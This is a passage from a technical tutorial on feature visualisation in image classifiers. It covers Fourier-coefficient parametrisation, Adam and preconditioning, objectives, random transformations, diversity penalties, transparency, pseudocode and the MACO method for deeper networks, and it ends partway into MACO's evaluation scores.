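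All of this comes from the scaling. Without it, $S$ is the identity matrix, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ cancel, and the update is the same as for pixels. Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015), in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise note that plain gradient descent trains identical network filters whether it works on their weights or on their Fourier coefficients. They add that this is true of any invertible linear transformation, which is wrong because the scaled Fourier transform is invertible and changes the update by $S^2$. Only transformations that preserve lengths, up to a constant factor, leave plain gradient descent unaffected.

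Some later descriptions of the method omit the scaling. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) both give the formula $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$. With this formula, plain gradient ascent would give exactly the same result as optimising the pixels directly. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) includes the scaling, as a weight that boosts the low frequencies.

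Preconditioning is the standard technique of multiplying a gradient by a fixed matrix before taking the step. Any linear change of coordinates $x = Bz$ has the same effect as preconditioning the pixel gradient with $BB^{\mathsf T}$. Here that matrix is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}S^2\mathcal{F}$. Because every $s(f)^2$ is positive, the update is zero only where the pixel gradient is zero, and anywhere else a small enough step still raises the activation. The pixel and frequency versions therefore have the same maxima.

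### What Adam does to the ratio

In practice the optimiser is Adam, which changes the calculation. For each number it adjusts, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the derivative and a running average $v$ of the derivative's square. It then takes the step

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a derivative stays the same from step to step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1, and the coefficient moves by about $\eta$ however large or small the derivative is. This cancels the scaling on the way back. Only the scaling on the way forward is left, so the image moves by about $\eta\,s(f)$ at each frequency. The ratio between the coarsest and the finest horizontal wave falls from 4,096 to 128/2 = 64.

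The figure of 64 is derived from Adam's update rule, not from a measurement. The derivation assumes steady derivatives. When a derivative keeps changing sign, $m$ shrinks towards zero but $v$ does not, so the coefficient moves by less than $\eta$. On the first step the result is exact apart from $\epsilon$, because each average then contains a single value. Olah and his co-authors used a learning rate of 0.05, so the first step moves the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient by 0.05, five times the standard deviation of the random starting values.

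In Fourier coordinates, Adam favours coarse waves less strongly than plain ascent does, but the strength of an artefact doesn't change how much it favours them. If the artefact in the earlier example were a thousand times as strong as the coarse wave, plain ascent would favour the coarse wave by only about 4 to 1, while Adam would still favour it by about 64 to 1. Adam on pixels doesn't limit artefacts in this way, because each pixel's derivative mixes the artefact with everything else and Adam can only rescale the mixture.

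For the same reason, the Fourier transform affects Adam's updates even without the scaling. Rippel and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam converged two to five times faster when the optimiser adjusted the filters' Fourier coefficients. They attribute this to a typical filter consisting of a few waves, which lets Adam change a few numbers a lot and the rest very little. Their experiments optimised network weights, so they support the argument about Adam but do not show that visualisations improve.

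### Why the scaling follows photographs

The scaling makes the coefficients of photographs roughly equal in size. Olah and colleagues give a more general reason for it, which is that decorrelating and whitening the data is a good first guess at a preconditioner. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

To see how the Fourier transform removes correlations that are the same everywhere in the image, take a single row of $N$ pixels, with $x[m]$ now standing for brightness minus its average, and treat the row as a loop. Let $r(d)$ be the covariance of two pixels $d$ places apart. With $\hat{x}(u)$ for the orthonormal Fourier coefficient at frequency $u$, and a bar for the complex conjugate, the covariance of two coefficients is

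$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{x}(u)\,\overline{\hat{x}(v)}\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} r(d)\,e^{-2\pi i u d/N}\;\sum_{m} e^{-2\pi i (u-v)m/N}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ differ, the terms of the last sum are evenly spaced around a circle and add up to zero. If they are equal, the last sum is $N$, which leaves the average power at that frequency. The covariance matrix, which had an entry for every pair of pixels, thus becomes diagonal, with one number per frequency. Dividing each coefficient by the square root of its power completes the whitening. For photographs, this square root falls roughly as $1/f$, as does the frequency scaling.

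Up to a constant, the preconditioner $\mathcal{F}^{-1}S^2\mathcal{F}$ is therefore the covariance matrix of the pixels in photographs. Plain gradient ascent in the Fourier parametrisation spreads each pixel's gradient to the other pixels in proportion to their covariance with it in photographs. The colour matrix does the same across the red, green and blue channels.

The argument shows only that the resulting coefficients are uncorrelated, although *Feature Visualization* describes them as independent variables. Suppose a row of pixels, half dark and half light, is shifted by a random distance $d$ around the loop. The shift multiplies the coefficient at frequency $u$ by $e^{-2\pi i u d/N}$. Averaged over all shifts, the covariance between the coefficients at $u = 1$ and $u = 3$ is zero. But the two are completely dependent, because the phase of the first gives the value of $d$, which determines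 the phase of the second.

Uncorrelated coefficients are also independent if the pixel values jointly follow a normal distribution. Photographs don't meet this condition, because their edges depend on waves lining up. The random starting image very nearly meets it. That image has about the right amount of each wave, but the phases are unrelated, so it has soft blotches and no edges. Any alignment of the waves has to come from the unit's gradient.

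Whitening does not guarantee a faster search. The ideal preconditioner depends on the curvature of the function $a(x)$, which differs from one unit to another, while the covariance of photographs is the same for all of them. The covariance may still be a reasonable stand-in, since the network learned from photographs, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### Steepest in which sense

Preconditioning also has a geometric interpretation. The direction of steepest ascent is the one that raises the activation most for a given size of change, so it depends on how we measure size. The usual measure, L2, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and it makes the gradient the steepest direction. The L∞ measure is the largest change to any pixel. Every other pixel can change by the same amount without increasing the size, so the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient at each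 pixel. In the decorrelated measure, the size of a change is the length of the corresponding change in $z$, and the steepest direction is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}S^2\mathcal{F}\,\nabla a$.

A two-pixel image shows how much the three steps can differ. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1), the sum of a common part (1, 1) and a difference (2, −2). The L2 step is proportional to (3, −1). The L∞ step is proportional to (1, −1), which is pure difference, the finest pattern two pixels can form. If $s$ is 4 for the common part and 1 for the difference, the decorrelated step is 4² × (1, 1) + 1² × (2, −2) = (18, 14). This step brightens both pixels, although brightening the second one alone would lower the activation.

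Olah and colleagues displayed the three directions for a real network and found the same pattern, with more high-frequency detail in the L∞ direction than in the ordinary gradient and less in the decorrelated direction. Adam's first step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the L∞ direction. Part of the noise in pixel-based images produced with Adam may therefore come from the optimiser rather than from the pixel parametrisation.

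Baust and colleagues arrived at a related method from the mathematics of Sobolev spaces, which measure functions partly by how steeply they change. Their measure of size adds a charge for steep slopes in the change $h$:

$$\|h\|^2_{H^1} = \|h\|^2_{L^2} + \gamma\,\|\nabla h\|^2_{L^2}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\nabla h$ here means the slope of $h$ across the image. The steepest direction under this measure is the Sobolev gradient, $(\mathrm{Id} - \gamma\Delta)^{-1}\nabla a$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity and $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives across and down the image. The operator in front of $\nabla a$ does not depend on the image, so a program can apply it as a fixed filter.

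The Laplacian multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $-4\pi^2f^2$, so the Sobolev filter multiplies it by $1/(1+4\pi^2\gamma f^2)$. At high frequencies this falls as $1/f^2$, as the squared Fourier scaling does. A Gaussian blur's multiplier eventually falls far more steeply, and Baust and colleagues found that Sobolev filters gave crisper detail than Gaussian ones. The table shows each method's effect on one step of plain ascent, relative to its effect on the coarsest wave of the 128-pixel image. The blur width and $\gamma$ are illustrative.

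| Wave | Gradient blurred with $\sigma = 1$ | Sobolev gradient with $\gamma = 1$ | Scaled Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle across the image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four cycles across the image | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.063 |
| One cycle in ten pixels | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.0061 |
| One cycle in four pixels | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00098 |
| Finest horizontal wave | 0.0072 | 0.092 | 0.00024 |

Both filters weaken the finest patterns but treat all waves longer than about ten pixels much alike, whereas the Fourier scaling also gives more weight to a wave spanning the whole image than to one a quarter as long. This may be why Baust and colleagues obtained only fine detail when they smoothed the gradient alone. Their filters were 9 or 11 pixels wide, too small to distinguish between much longer waves.

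In a test of reconstructed photographs, a total-variation penalty gave 44.0 per cent correct classifications for VGG19 and 5.9 per cent for DenseNet121, only slightly more than smoothing the gradient alone. Changing the measure can therefore work about as well as adding an explicit penalty, without changing the objective, though neither worked well on DenseNet121, the deeper network.

### A faster search or a different destination

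Preconditioning could improve the pictures by taking the optimiser to the same maximum sooner or by leading it to a different one. Each local maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. Changing the coordinates leaves the maxima in place but can alter their basins, so the same starting point can lead to a different maximum.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with an optimiser that minimises $(z^2-1)^2$ for each of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Each number can end at 1 or −1. If the optimiser adjusts them separately from random starting values, they end with opposite signs half the time. If it instead adjusts a private part of each number, $p$ and $q$, and a shared part $r$, so that $x = p + r$ and $y = q + r$, the same solutions are still available, but those with equal signs have larger basins of attraction.

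In an example with two numbers, gradient descent changes each number $z$ at the rate $g(z) = 4z(1-z^2)$. At the starting values $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.1$, the rates are 1.50 and −0.40. If the numbers are adjusted separately, $y$ falls to −1. If they also have a shared part, $y$ changes at the rate $g(x) + 2g(y)$, initially about 0.71, so it rises through zero to 1. The coefficient of a coarse wave is likewise shared by many distant pixels, and giving it more weight makes those pixels change together.

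Changing the coordinates can alter the basins, but Olah and colleagues left open whether this explains the better pictures. On the one hand, ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged and was only moving very slowly. On the other hand, the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

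The first observation shows that an unfinished pixel run is weak evidence about where it would end. The ratio of 4,096 means that plain ascent on pixels needs 4,096 steps to move the coarsest wave as far as the Fourier version moves it in one, if the gradient stays constant and the step sizes are set so that the finest wave moves equally far in both versions. A complete run in *Feature Visualization* had 2,560 steps. We would expect the second observation if the preconditioner selects among maxima, but also if the run stopped before the fine patterns had time to grow.

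The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because the gradient of a deep network depends on what is already in the image. Later steps build on whatever appears first, whether broad shapes or fine patterns, so a difference in how fast frequencies change can also affect which image the optimisation ends up with.

### Comparing pixels with Fourier coefficients

The Lucid tutorial prints scores for one unit in InceptionV1, channel 2 of the layer mixed4a. After 512 steps on a 128-pixel image, the objective was 808.8 with pixels and 1,191.0 with Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours, 47 per cent higher. These figures illustrate the effect but are not a controlled test, because they come from one run each on one unit, with random starting images and random transformations. The tutorial also switches on the Fourier coefficients and colour decorrelation together, so the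 gain could come from either.

Even a reliable gain in score would not show that the pictures are better. The standard random transformations are meant to make the picture clearer, but for another channel of the same layer, the tutorial reports a score of 1,151 with them and 2,420 without them. A method that was only faster would also give a higher score after a fixed number of steps.

Settings such as step size also make a fair comparison hard, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. The Lucid notebook that reproduces their figures runs Adam at the same learning rate for pixels and Fourier coefficients. By the derivation above, the first step then changes a 128-pixel image by roughly the same overall amount in both versions, but the same rate may not suit both later on. The notebook saves images at intervals up to step 2,048 and can run without random transformations. Like the tutorial, however,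 it has only one switch that controls frequency and colour together. A better test would change only the frequency coordinates, tune the learning rate separately for each version and repeat the runs over many units and starting images.

Results from style transfer suggest that the benefit is not limited to visualising single units. Style transfer redraws one picture in the style of another by optimising an image to match certain activations of a classifier. Almost everyone uses VGG for this, because other networks give poor results. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports attractive results from a non-VGG network after replacing pixels with scaled Fourier coefficients. It explains that most modern networks have checkerboard artefacts in their gradients, which make the optimisation harder. The evidence consists of example pictures, but the objective did not change.

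*Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph instead of random values and changes it to excite a unit more strongly. It compares several ways of parametrising the image and recommends Fourier coefficients for most purposes, on the grounds that they alter the basins of attraction and so give more natural images. Comparing finished pictures cannot confirm that explanation, because a difference in optimisation speed could produce the same result. The method also penalises images whose internal activations differ from the photograph's, which limits the results that any parametrisation can reach.

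*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020) comes closest to a direct test, although its purpose was to work out from a finished image which combination of units the optimiser had been exciting. The method searches for the combination whose gradient at that image is closest to zero, so it depends on the image being near a maximum. Reinbold and Westermann therefore ran the optimisation for a long time. For InceptionV1, they used 3,000 steps of Adam followed by 500 of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from its recent steps, and applied no random transformations.

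With pixels, they recovered the original combination to within about 10 degrees on a layer of 512 channels. They then ran Adam for another 500 steps towards the recovered combination, and almost all the images kept their structure. This suggests the pixel runs had largely settled, unlike those Olah and colleagues described.

Reinbold and Westermann then compared pixels, unscaled Fourier coefficients and scaled Fourier coefficients on InceptionV1 and a small DenseNet. Image quality differed notably between the three, but recovery accuracy did not. If recovery works only near a maximum, all three versions probably ended near one, and because the images differed, probably not the same one. This suggests that the coordinates affect which maximum the search reaches, as well as speeding it up. The evidence is indirect because they judged image quality by eye and did not set out to compare the maxima.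 A small gradient can also mean that the search has reached a flat region rather than a maximum.

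## Objectives, random transformations and diversity

The Fourier pipeline turns a table of coefficients into an image, but feature visualisation also needs an objective, which is a number to maximise. For the same channel, a researcher can maximise either the response at one position or the average response over the whole image, and these two objectives will produce different images.

### What to maximise

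Let $A_k[i,j]$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a layer with $H \times W$ positions, and let $S_c$ be the score that the network's last layer gives to class $c$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | $A_k[i,j]$ | One instance of the pattern |
| Whole channel | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_k[i,j]$ | Copies of the pattern all over the image |
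| Direction $v$ | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k v_k A_k[i,j]$ | A blend of several channels' patterns |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{i,j,k} A_k[i,j]^2$ | Patterns that excite many channels |
| Class score | $S_c$ | Several aspects of the class in one image |
| Class probability | $e^{S_c}/\sum_j e^{S_j}$ | A less clear image of the class |

A neuron depends only on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field, so a neuron objective produces a single instance of the pattern. Lucent uses the neuron at the centre of the map by default. Pixels outside the receptive field do not affect the score, but in the Fourier version they still change because every wave crosses the whole image. A viewer can mistake these changes for part of the pattern.

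The neurons in a channel share a filter, so a pattern that excites one would excite the others if it appeared in their patches. Each extra copy raises the channel's average activation, so the optimiser tiles the image with copies, as Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* are of this kind. The tiling results from the objective and does not show that the unit prefers repeated patterns. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) count repetition among the main faults of existing methods. They replace maximisation with an objective that matches the distribution of activations in earlier layers to the distribution for real images, which discourages repetition unless the real images contain it.

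Averaging over positions can also hide differences between units. One neuron may respond to a bright stripe only in the middle of its patch, while another responds to the stripe anywhere in the patch. Maximising a channel of either kind gives a picture full of stripes. Cadena, Weis and colleagues therefore maximised single neurons, using images the size of the receptive field, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018).

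The Lucid tutorial reads activations before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron with a negative total still passes back a gradient.

For a direction $v$, the weighted sum in the table rewards a strong response along $v$ and ignores the layer's other activity. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses directions that represent human concepts, such as "cat" or "pool table", and instead maximises the similarity $A \cdot v / \|A\|$, which penalises activity outside the direction. With two channels and $v = (1, 0)$, activations of (10, 10) have a higher weighted sum than activations of (5, 1), at 10 against 5, but a lower similarity, at 0.71 against 0.98.

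The sum of two channels is a simple example of a direction. In the Lucid tutorial, channels 476 and 465 of the layer mixed4a reached 1,151 and 1,785 in separate images, or 2,936 in total. A single image optimised for their sum reached 2,312. These are single runs, but they suggest that one image could not fully satisfy both objectives.

### Class scores and probabilities

The optimiser can raise a class's probability by adding evidence for that class or by removing evidence for the others. Suppose a network has only two classes and an image scores 5 for "bell pepper" and 8 for "cucumber". The probability of a pepper is about 0.05. Raising the pepper score to 11 increases the probability to about 0.95. Lowering the cucumber score to 2 has the same effect, but the image then looks no more like a pepper.

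The derivatives show that this is a general problem. With $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial S_c} = 1 - p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial S_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq c).$$

Maximising the softmax probability of a class always puts as much total weight on lowering rival scores as on raising the chosen one, because the probabilities add up to 1. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for maximising the score before the softmax. They also tried maximising the probability and got poor images.

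Olah and colleagues also got better images from the scores, but they mention another possible cause: the softmax may be hard to optimise through. When $p_c$ is tiny, its gradient is tiny too. Maximising $\log p_c$ removes that small factor, yet they found it no better than maximising $p_c$. For any image, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, which Adam largely cancels. Small gradients are therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

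### Random transformations

Transformation robustness means searching for an image that still excites the unit after small random changes. If $\tau$ is a transformation drawn from a set $T$, and $x(z)$ is the image built from the coefficients $z$, the problem becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[\,a(\tau(x(z)))\,\big].$$

Computing this average exactly would take one pass through the network for every possible transformation. The program instead draws one transformation at each step and follows its gradient, which is correct on average. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* is, in order:

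1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it, which means shifting it at random, by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

If each jitter can shift the image in either direction along both axes, there are about 17 million combinations of transformations, so the network rarely receives the same version twice in the 2,560 steps.

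A simple unit shows why random shifts weaken fine patterns. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the only transformation is a horizontal shift, equally likely to be any whole number of pixels from $-D$ to $D$. On average, this multiplies the contribution of a wave of horizontal frequency $f$ by

$$\frac{1}{2D+1}\sum_{d=-D}^{D}\cos(2\pi f d).$$

With $D = 2$, the factor is 0.998 for a 128-pixel wave, 0.65 for a ten-pixel wave and −0.2 for a four-pixel wave. The four-pixel wave loses most of its influence because some shifts put its crests where its troughs were. Deep units are not weighted sums of pixels, so their figures will differ, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses influence in the same way.

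Rotation and scaling have the same effect away from the centre. In a 128-pixel image, rotating by 5 degrees moves a point at the middle of one edge by 5.6 pixels, and scaling by 1.05 moves it by 3.2 pixels. These shifts are large enough to misalign a four-pixel pattern but would leave a dog's ear recognisable.

### Why a lower score can mean a clearer picture

Transformations reduce the activation that optimisation reaches. In the Lucid tutorial's single runs on channel 476 of mixed4a, the score fell from 2,420 without transformations to 1,853 with a 2-pixel jitter and 1,196 with a full set. The full set differed from the 2017 recipe. It scaled the image by 0.80 to 1.19 and rotated it by up to 10 degrees, but used smaller jitters, of 8 and 2 pixels.

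A drop in activation is expected, because an image's average activation over many positions cannot exceed its activation in the best one. Suppose image A gives an activation of 100 in one exact position and 20 in any other, while image B gives 60 everywhere. Without transformations, the optimiser selects A. With 25 equally likely shifts, A averages about 23 and B still gives 60, so the optimiser selects B. B is also more likely to be readable, because people recognise things by structures that a small shift doesn't destroy.

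Transformations that are too strong can make the picture unclear, even when the score is low. If the program rotated the image by up to 90 degrees, the picture for a unit that detects vertical lines would have to excite the unit at every angle in that range, and the resulting compromise would hide the unit's preference for vertical lines.

Recent work on image generators supports the idea that transformations do more than remove noise. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised units of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation. They optimised that representation instead of pixels. Some of the units were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate concepts that are mixed together in a layer. One such direction gave a muddy, crowd-like texture with weak transformations,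 but stronger transformations gave cables, which also appear in the direction's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the stronger transformations helped the optimiser escape an uninterpretable local maximum, though the evidence is one unit judged by eye.

Their figures also show that activation is a poor guide to how readable a picture is. One raw channel reached 14.3, against 3 to 5 in normal use, but its pictures were jumbles of fur, eyes and paws that were not easy to interpret. A direction from the autoencoder reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its pictures consistently showed diagonal strokes, which were easy to interpret.

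### Several different images of one unit

Repeating the optimisation from new random values does not reliably reveal everything that excites a unit. Cadena and colleagues tested this on a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes regardless of where their crests lie. The model's response stayed above 80 per cent of its maximum for every position of the crests, yet four of six runs ended at the same image.

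*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and penalises similarity between them. It borrows a measure of similarity from style transfer, the Gram matrix. For image $b$, its entries are

$$G^{(b)}_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} A^{(b)}_k[i,j]\; A^{(b)}_l[i,j].$$

An entry is large when channels $k$ and $l$ respond strongly at the same positions. The diversity term compares every pair of images:

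$$C = -\sum_{b}\sum_{b' \neq b} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)}) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^{(b')})}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G^{(b)})\|\;\|\mathrm{vec}(G^{(b')})\|},$$

where vec writes a matrix out as one long vector. The optimiser maximises the images' activations plus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A Lucid notebook uses four images of 128 pixels and $\lambda = 100$.

Summing over positions discards the layout of the image. Take a layer with two channels and two positions. If both channels have an activation of 2 at the left position and 0 at the right, all four entries of the Gram matrix are 4. Moving both responses to the right position gives the same matrix, so the similarity is 1. If one channel responds on the left and the other on the right, the off-diagonal entries fall to 0 and the similarity to the original matrix is 0.71. The optimiser therefore cannot lower the similarity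 by moving an object, but it can by changing which features occur together.

The diversity term can correct a first interpretation of a unit, as it does for unit 143 of mixed4a. Ordinary optimisation gives an image with two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has upward-curving edges, but they all share the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly fit this pattern and include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

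Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. An eye in one of several diverse images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. The argument about unit 143 is safer because it relies on images that excite the unit without containing eyes. The term can also divide things unnaturally. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to several kinds of ball, the diverse images do not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls.

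Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult, since too large a value produces images that barely excite the unit. Cadena and colleagues choose the largest value that keeps the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum. They also reward a larger minimum distance between any two images, because the average distance can be high even when the images form two tight groups. For 256 channels in an early layer of VGG-19, this increased the minimum distance by a factor of 2 to 100. The same network with random weights allowed much less variety, so the trained network learned its tolerance of this variety.

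Even a varied set of images may not cover everything that activates a unit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that feature visualisation was not designed to show several unrelated concepts at once. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) start from a reference image and look for changes that alter an earlier layer as much as possible without changing the unit's activation. This shows which changes the unit is insensitive to, which the image that activates it most cannot show.

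### Transparent images

A neuron's picture does not indicate which regions raised the activation and which are filler. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving each pixel an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and blending the image with a background:

$$\text{blended} = \alpha\, x + (1-\alpha)\,\text{background}.$$

The program draws a new background of smooth random noise at every step, so a region can become transparent only if its content hardly affects the neuron's activation. If the background were always black, transparency would only mark the places where black keeps the activation high.

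The optimiser would normally make every pixel opaque, because an opaque image gives it the most control. To prevent this, the method multiplies the objective by $1 - \bar\alpha$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average opacity. When half the image is opaque, making another 1 per cent of it opaque raises the objective only if the activation rises by more than about 2 per cent. When nine tenths is opaque, the activation has to rise by more than about 10 per cent. The boundary of the visible region therefore depends partly on this formula. MACO and *VITAL* leave the objective unchanged and derive transparency from the gradients accumulated during optimisation.

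### The complete algorithm

The pseudocode combines the Fourier pipeline with the 2017 transformations and the diversity term. With `B = 1` and `lam = 0`, it produces a single ordinary visualisation.

```
# choose: network, layer, channel k, image size N, seed,
#         number of images B, diversity weight lam
set_seed(seed)
z = 0.01 * (randn(B, 3, N, N//2 + 1) + 1j * randn(B, 3, N, N//2 + 1))
s = 1 / maximum(f, 1/N)                 # f = spatial frequency of each wave
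optimiser = Adam(z, learning_rate=0.05)

def picture(z):
    c = irfft2(N * s * z) / 4           # N = sqrt(w * h) for a square image
    return sigmoid((M / 0.462) @ c)     # colour matrix, at every pixel

def transform(x):
    x = jitter(pad(x, 16), 16)
    x = scale(x, choose(0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025, 1.05))
    x = rotate(x, choose(-5, -4, ..., 4, 5))
    return crop(jitter(x, 8), 16)

def objective(A, S):
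    return mean(A[k])                   # channel
    # or A[k, H//2, W//2]               # central neuron
    # or mean(v @ A)                    # direction v, at every position
    # or S[c]                           # class score before the softmax

for step in 1 ... 2560:
    A, S = network(transform(picture(z)))   # activations and class scores
    score = sum(objective(A[b], S[b]) for each image b)

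    for each image b:
        R = reshape(A[b], channels, H * W)
        G[b] = R @ R.T
        G[b] = G[b] / norm(G[b])
    similarity = sum(sum(G[a] * G[b]) for all a != b)

    total = score - lam * similarity
    z = optimiser.ascend(z, gradient(total, z))

show(picture(z))                        # without a transformation
```

For a transparent image, the program also optimises a grid of opacities. It blends the picture with a new background before calling `transform` and multiplies the score by $1 - \bar\alpha$.

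Anyone who publishes a visualisation should state the network and its weights, the layer, the objective, and whether the activation was read before or after the non-linearity. The image size, the constants of the parametrisation, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the result. So do the transformations, and the phrase "transformation robustness" does not specify them, since the 2017 article, the Lucid tutorial and a Lucid notebook that reproduces the article's figures all use different ranges. The notebook's example of transformations also uses Fourier coefficients, while its unregularised example uses pixels, so comparing the two shows the combined effect of the transformations and the parametrisation.

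A report should also state how many images the researchers made and how they chose which to show. Szokalski and Modrzejewski set a good example by publishing a table of settings, their code and their random seeds. They also disclose that they tried each unit with and without an extra noise step and reported the better result. For a diverse set, the report should give $\lambda$ and the layer where the program compared the images. Finally, the report should give the activation of the untransformed image next to the range that real images produce, so that readers can see how far it falls outside that range.

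## Larger networks: fixing the spectrum and adding stronger image priors

The 2017 method gives clear pictures for InceptionV1 and VGG, but the fine patterns return on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues documented this in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, using ResNet50V2 (a 50-layer convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT). They report that the method fails on such networks no matter how many random transformations it applies.

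To see what had gone wrong, Fel and colleagues made ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged their spectra. ImageNet is the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs on which most of these classifiers were trained. The visualisations had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that the frequency scaling stops working when a network is too deep, so high frequencies eventually come through.

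The Fourier parametrisation makes this plausible, because its scaling slows the growth of fine waves but does not limit their amplitude. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.05, a coefficient with a constant derivative moves by about 128 over 2,560 steps. In the 128-pixel image, that is enough to make a wave with a four-pixel period vary in brightness between about 0.24 and 0.76. Random shifts normally keep the derivative from staying constant, but they would not if the network responded to fine patterns at any position.

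Depth is less clearly the cause, because the averaged spectrum comes from the ViT alone, and a ViT differs from VGG in design as well as depth. Transformers also have their own grid-like artefacts.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues' remedy, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), takes the strength of each wave out of the optimiser's control. It writes every Fourier coefficient in terms of its magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$:

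$$F(u,v) = r(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}.$$

The coefficient $8+8i$ from the 4 × 4 example has $r \approx 11.3$ and $\varphi = 45°$. MACO can change the 45°, which slides the stripes along, but it cannot make them stronger or weaker. The magnitudes stay at their average over the photographs in ImageNet, and the optimiser solves

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim T}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

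In outline, the program is:

```
r = mean(abs(rfft2(photo)) for photo in ImageNet)   # computed once
phi = starting phases
for step in 1 ... 256:
    x = irfft2(r * exp(1j * phi))
    seen = random_crop_and_resize(x + uniform_noise(-0.1, 0.1))
    a = network(seen)[unit]
    saved.append(gradient(a, x))                     # for the transparency map
    phi = optimiser.ascend(phi, gradient(a, phi))
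show(irfft2(r * exp(1j * phi)))
```

The only random transformations left are the noise, which changes each value by up to 0.1, and the crop, which covers a quarter of the image on average. The optimiser adjusts half as many numbers as in the Fourier version, and there is no penalty weight or frequency scaling to tune.

The derivative with respect to a phase shows how the search proceeds. Let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to one coefficient, written as a complex number with angle $\theta$. Then

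$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = r\,|g|\,\sin(\theta - \varphi).$$

Ascent turns the wave until its phase matches $\theta$, where the derivative is zero. The gradient is proportional to $r$, so plain ascent would turn coarse waves faster than fine ones. NAdam, the variant of Adam that Fel and colleagues used, largely cancels that difference. Turning a strong wave still changes the image more than turning a weak one, so coarse structure keeps the advantage it has in the Fourier version.

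Fixing the magnitude of every frequency also fixes the overall strength of the image. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed only the overall strength, so the optimiser could still move energy from coarse waves to fine ones.

Fel and colleagues justify the choice of phase by citing psychophysical experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. The experimental literature is not unanimous, however. The title of one paper they cite for this claim, by Guyader and colleagues, describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process".

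MACO also produces a transparency map, using the pixel gradients it already has to compute to find the gradient with respect to the phases. It averages these pixel gradients over all steps, much as the attribution method SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Regions with a large average become opaque and the rest fade out. The map therefore shows where the gradients were large during the run, which need not be exactly where the finished image excites the unit.

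### MACO's scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct pixel optimisation. Both baselines used ten transformations from the Lucid library. The networks were ResNet50V2, a ViT and FlexiViT (a transformer that works with patches of different sizes). Each score is based on 500 visualisations of class outputs.

The plausibility score measures how far a visualisation lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set of visualisations with photographs of the same classes, using the last layer of another classifier, Inception v3. Lower scores are better for both.

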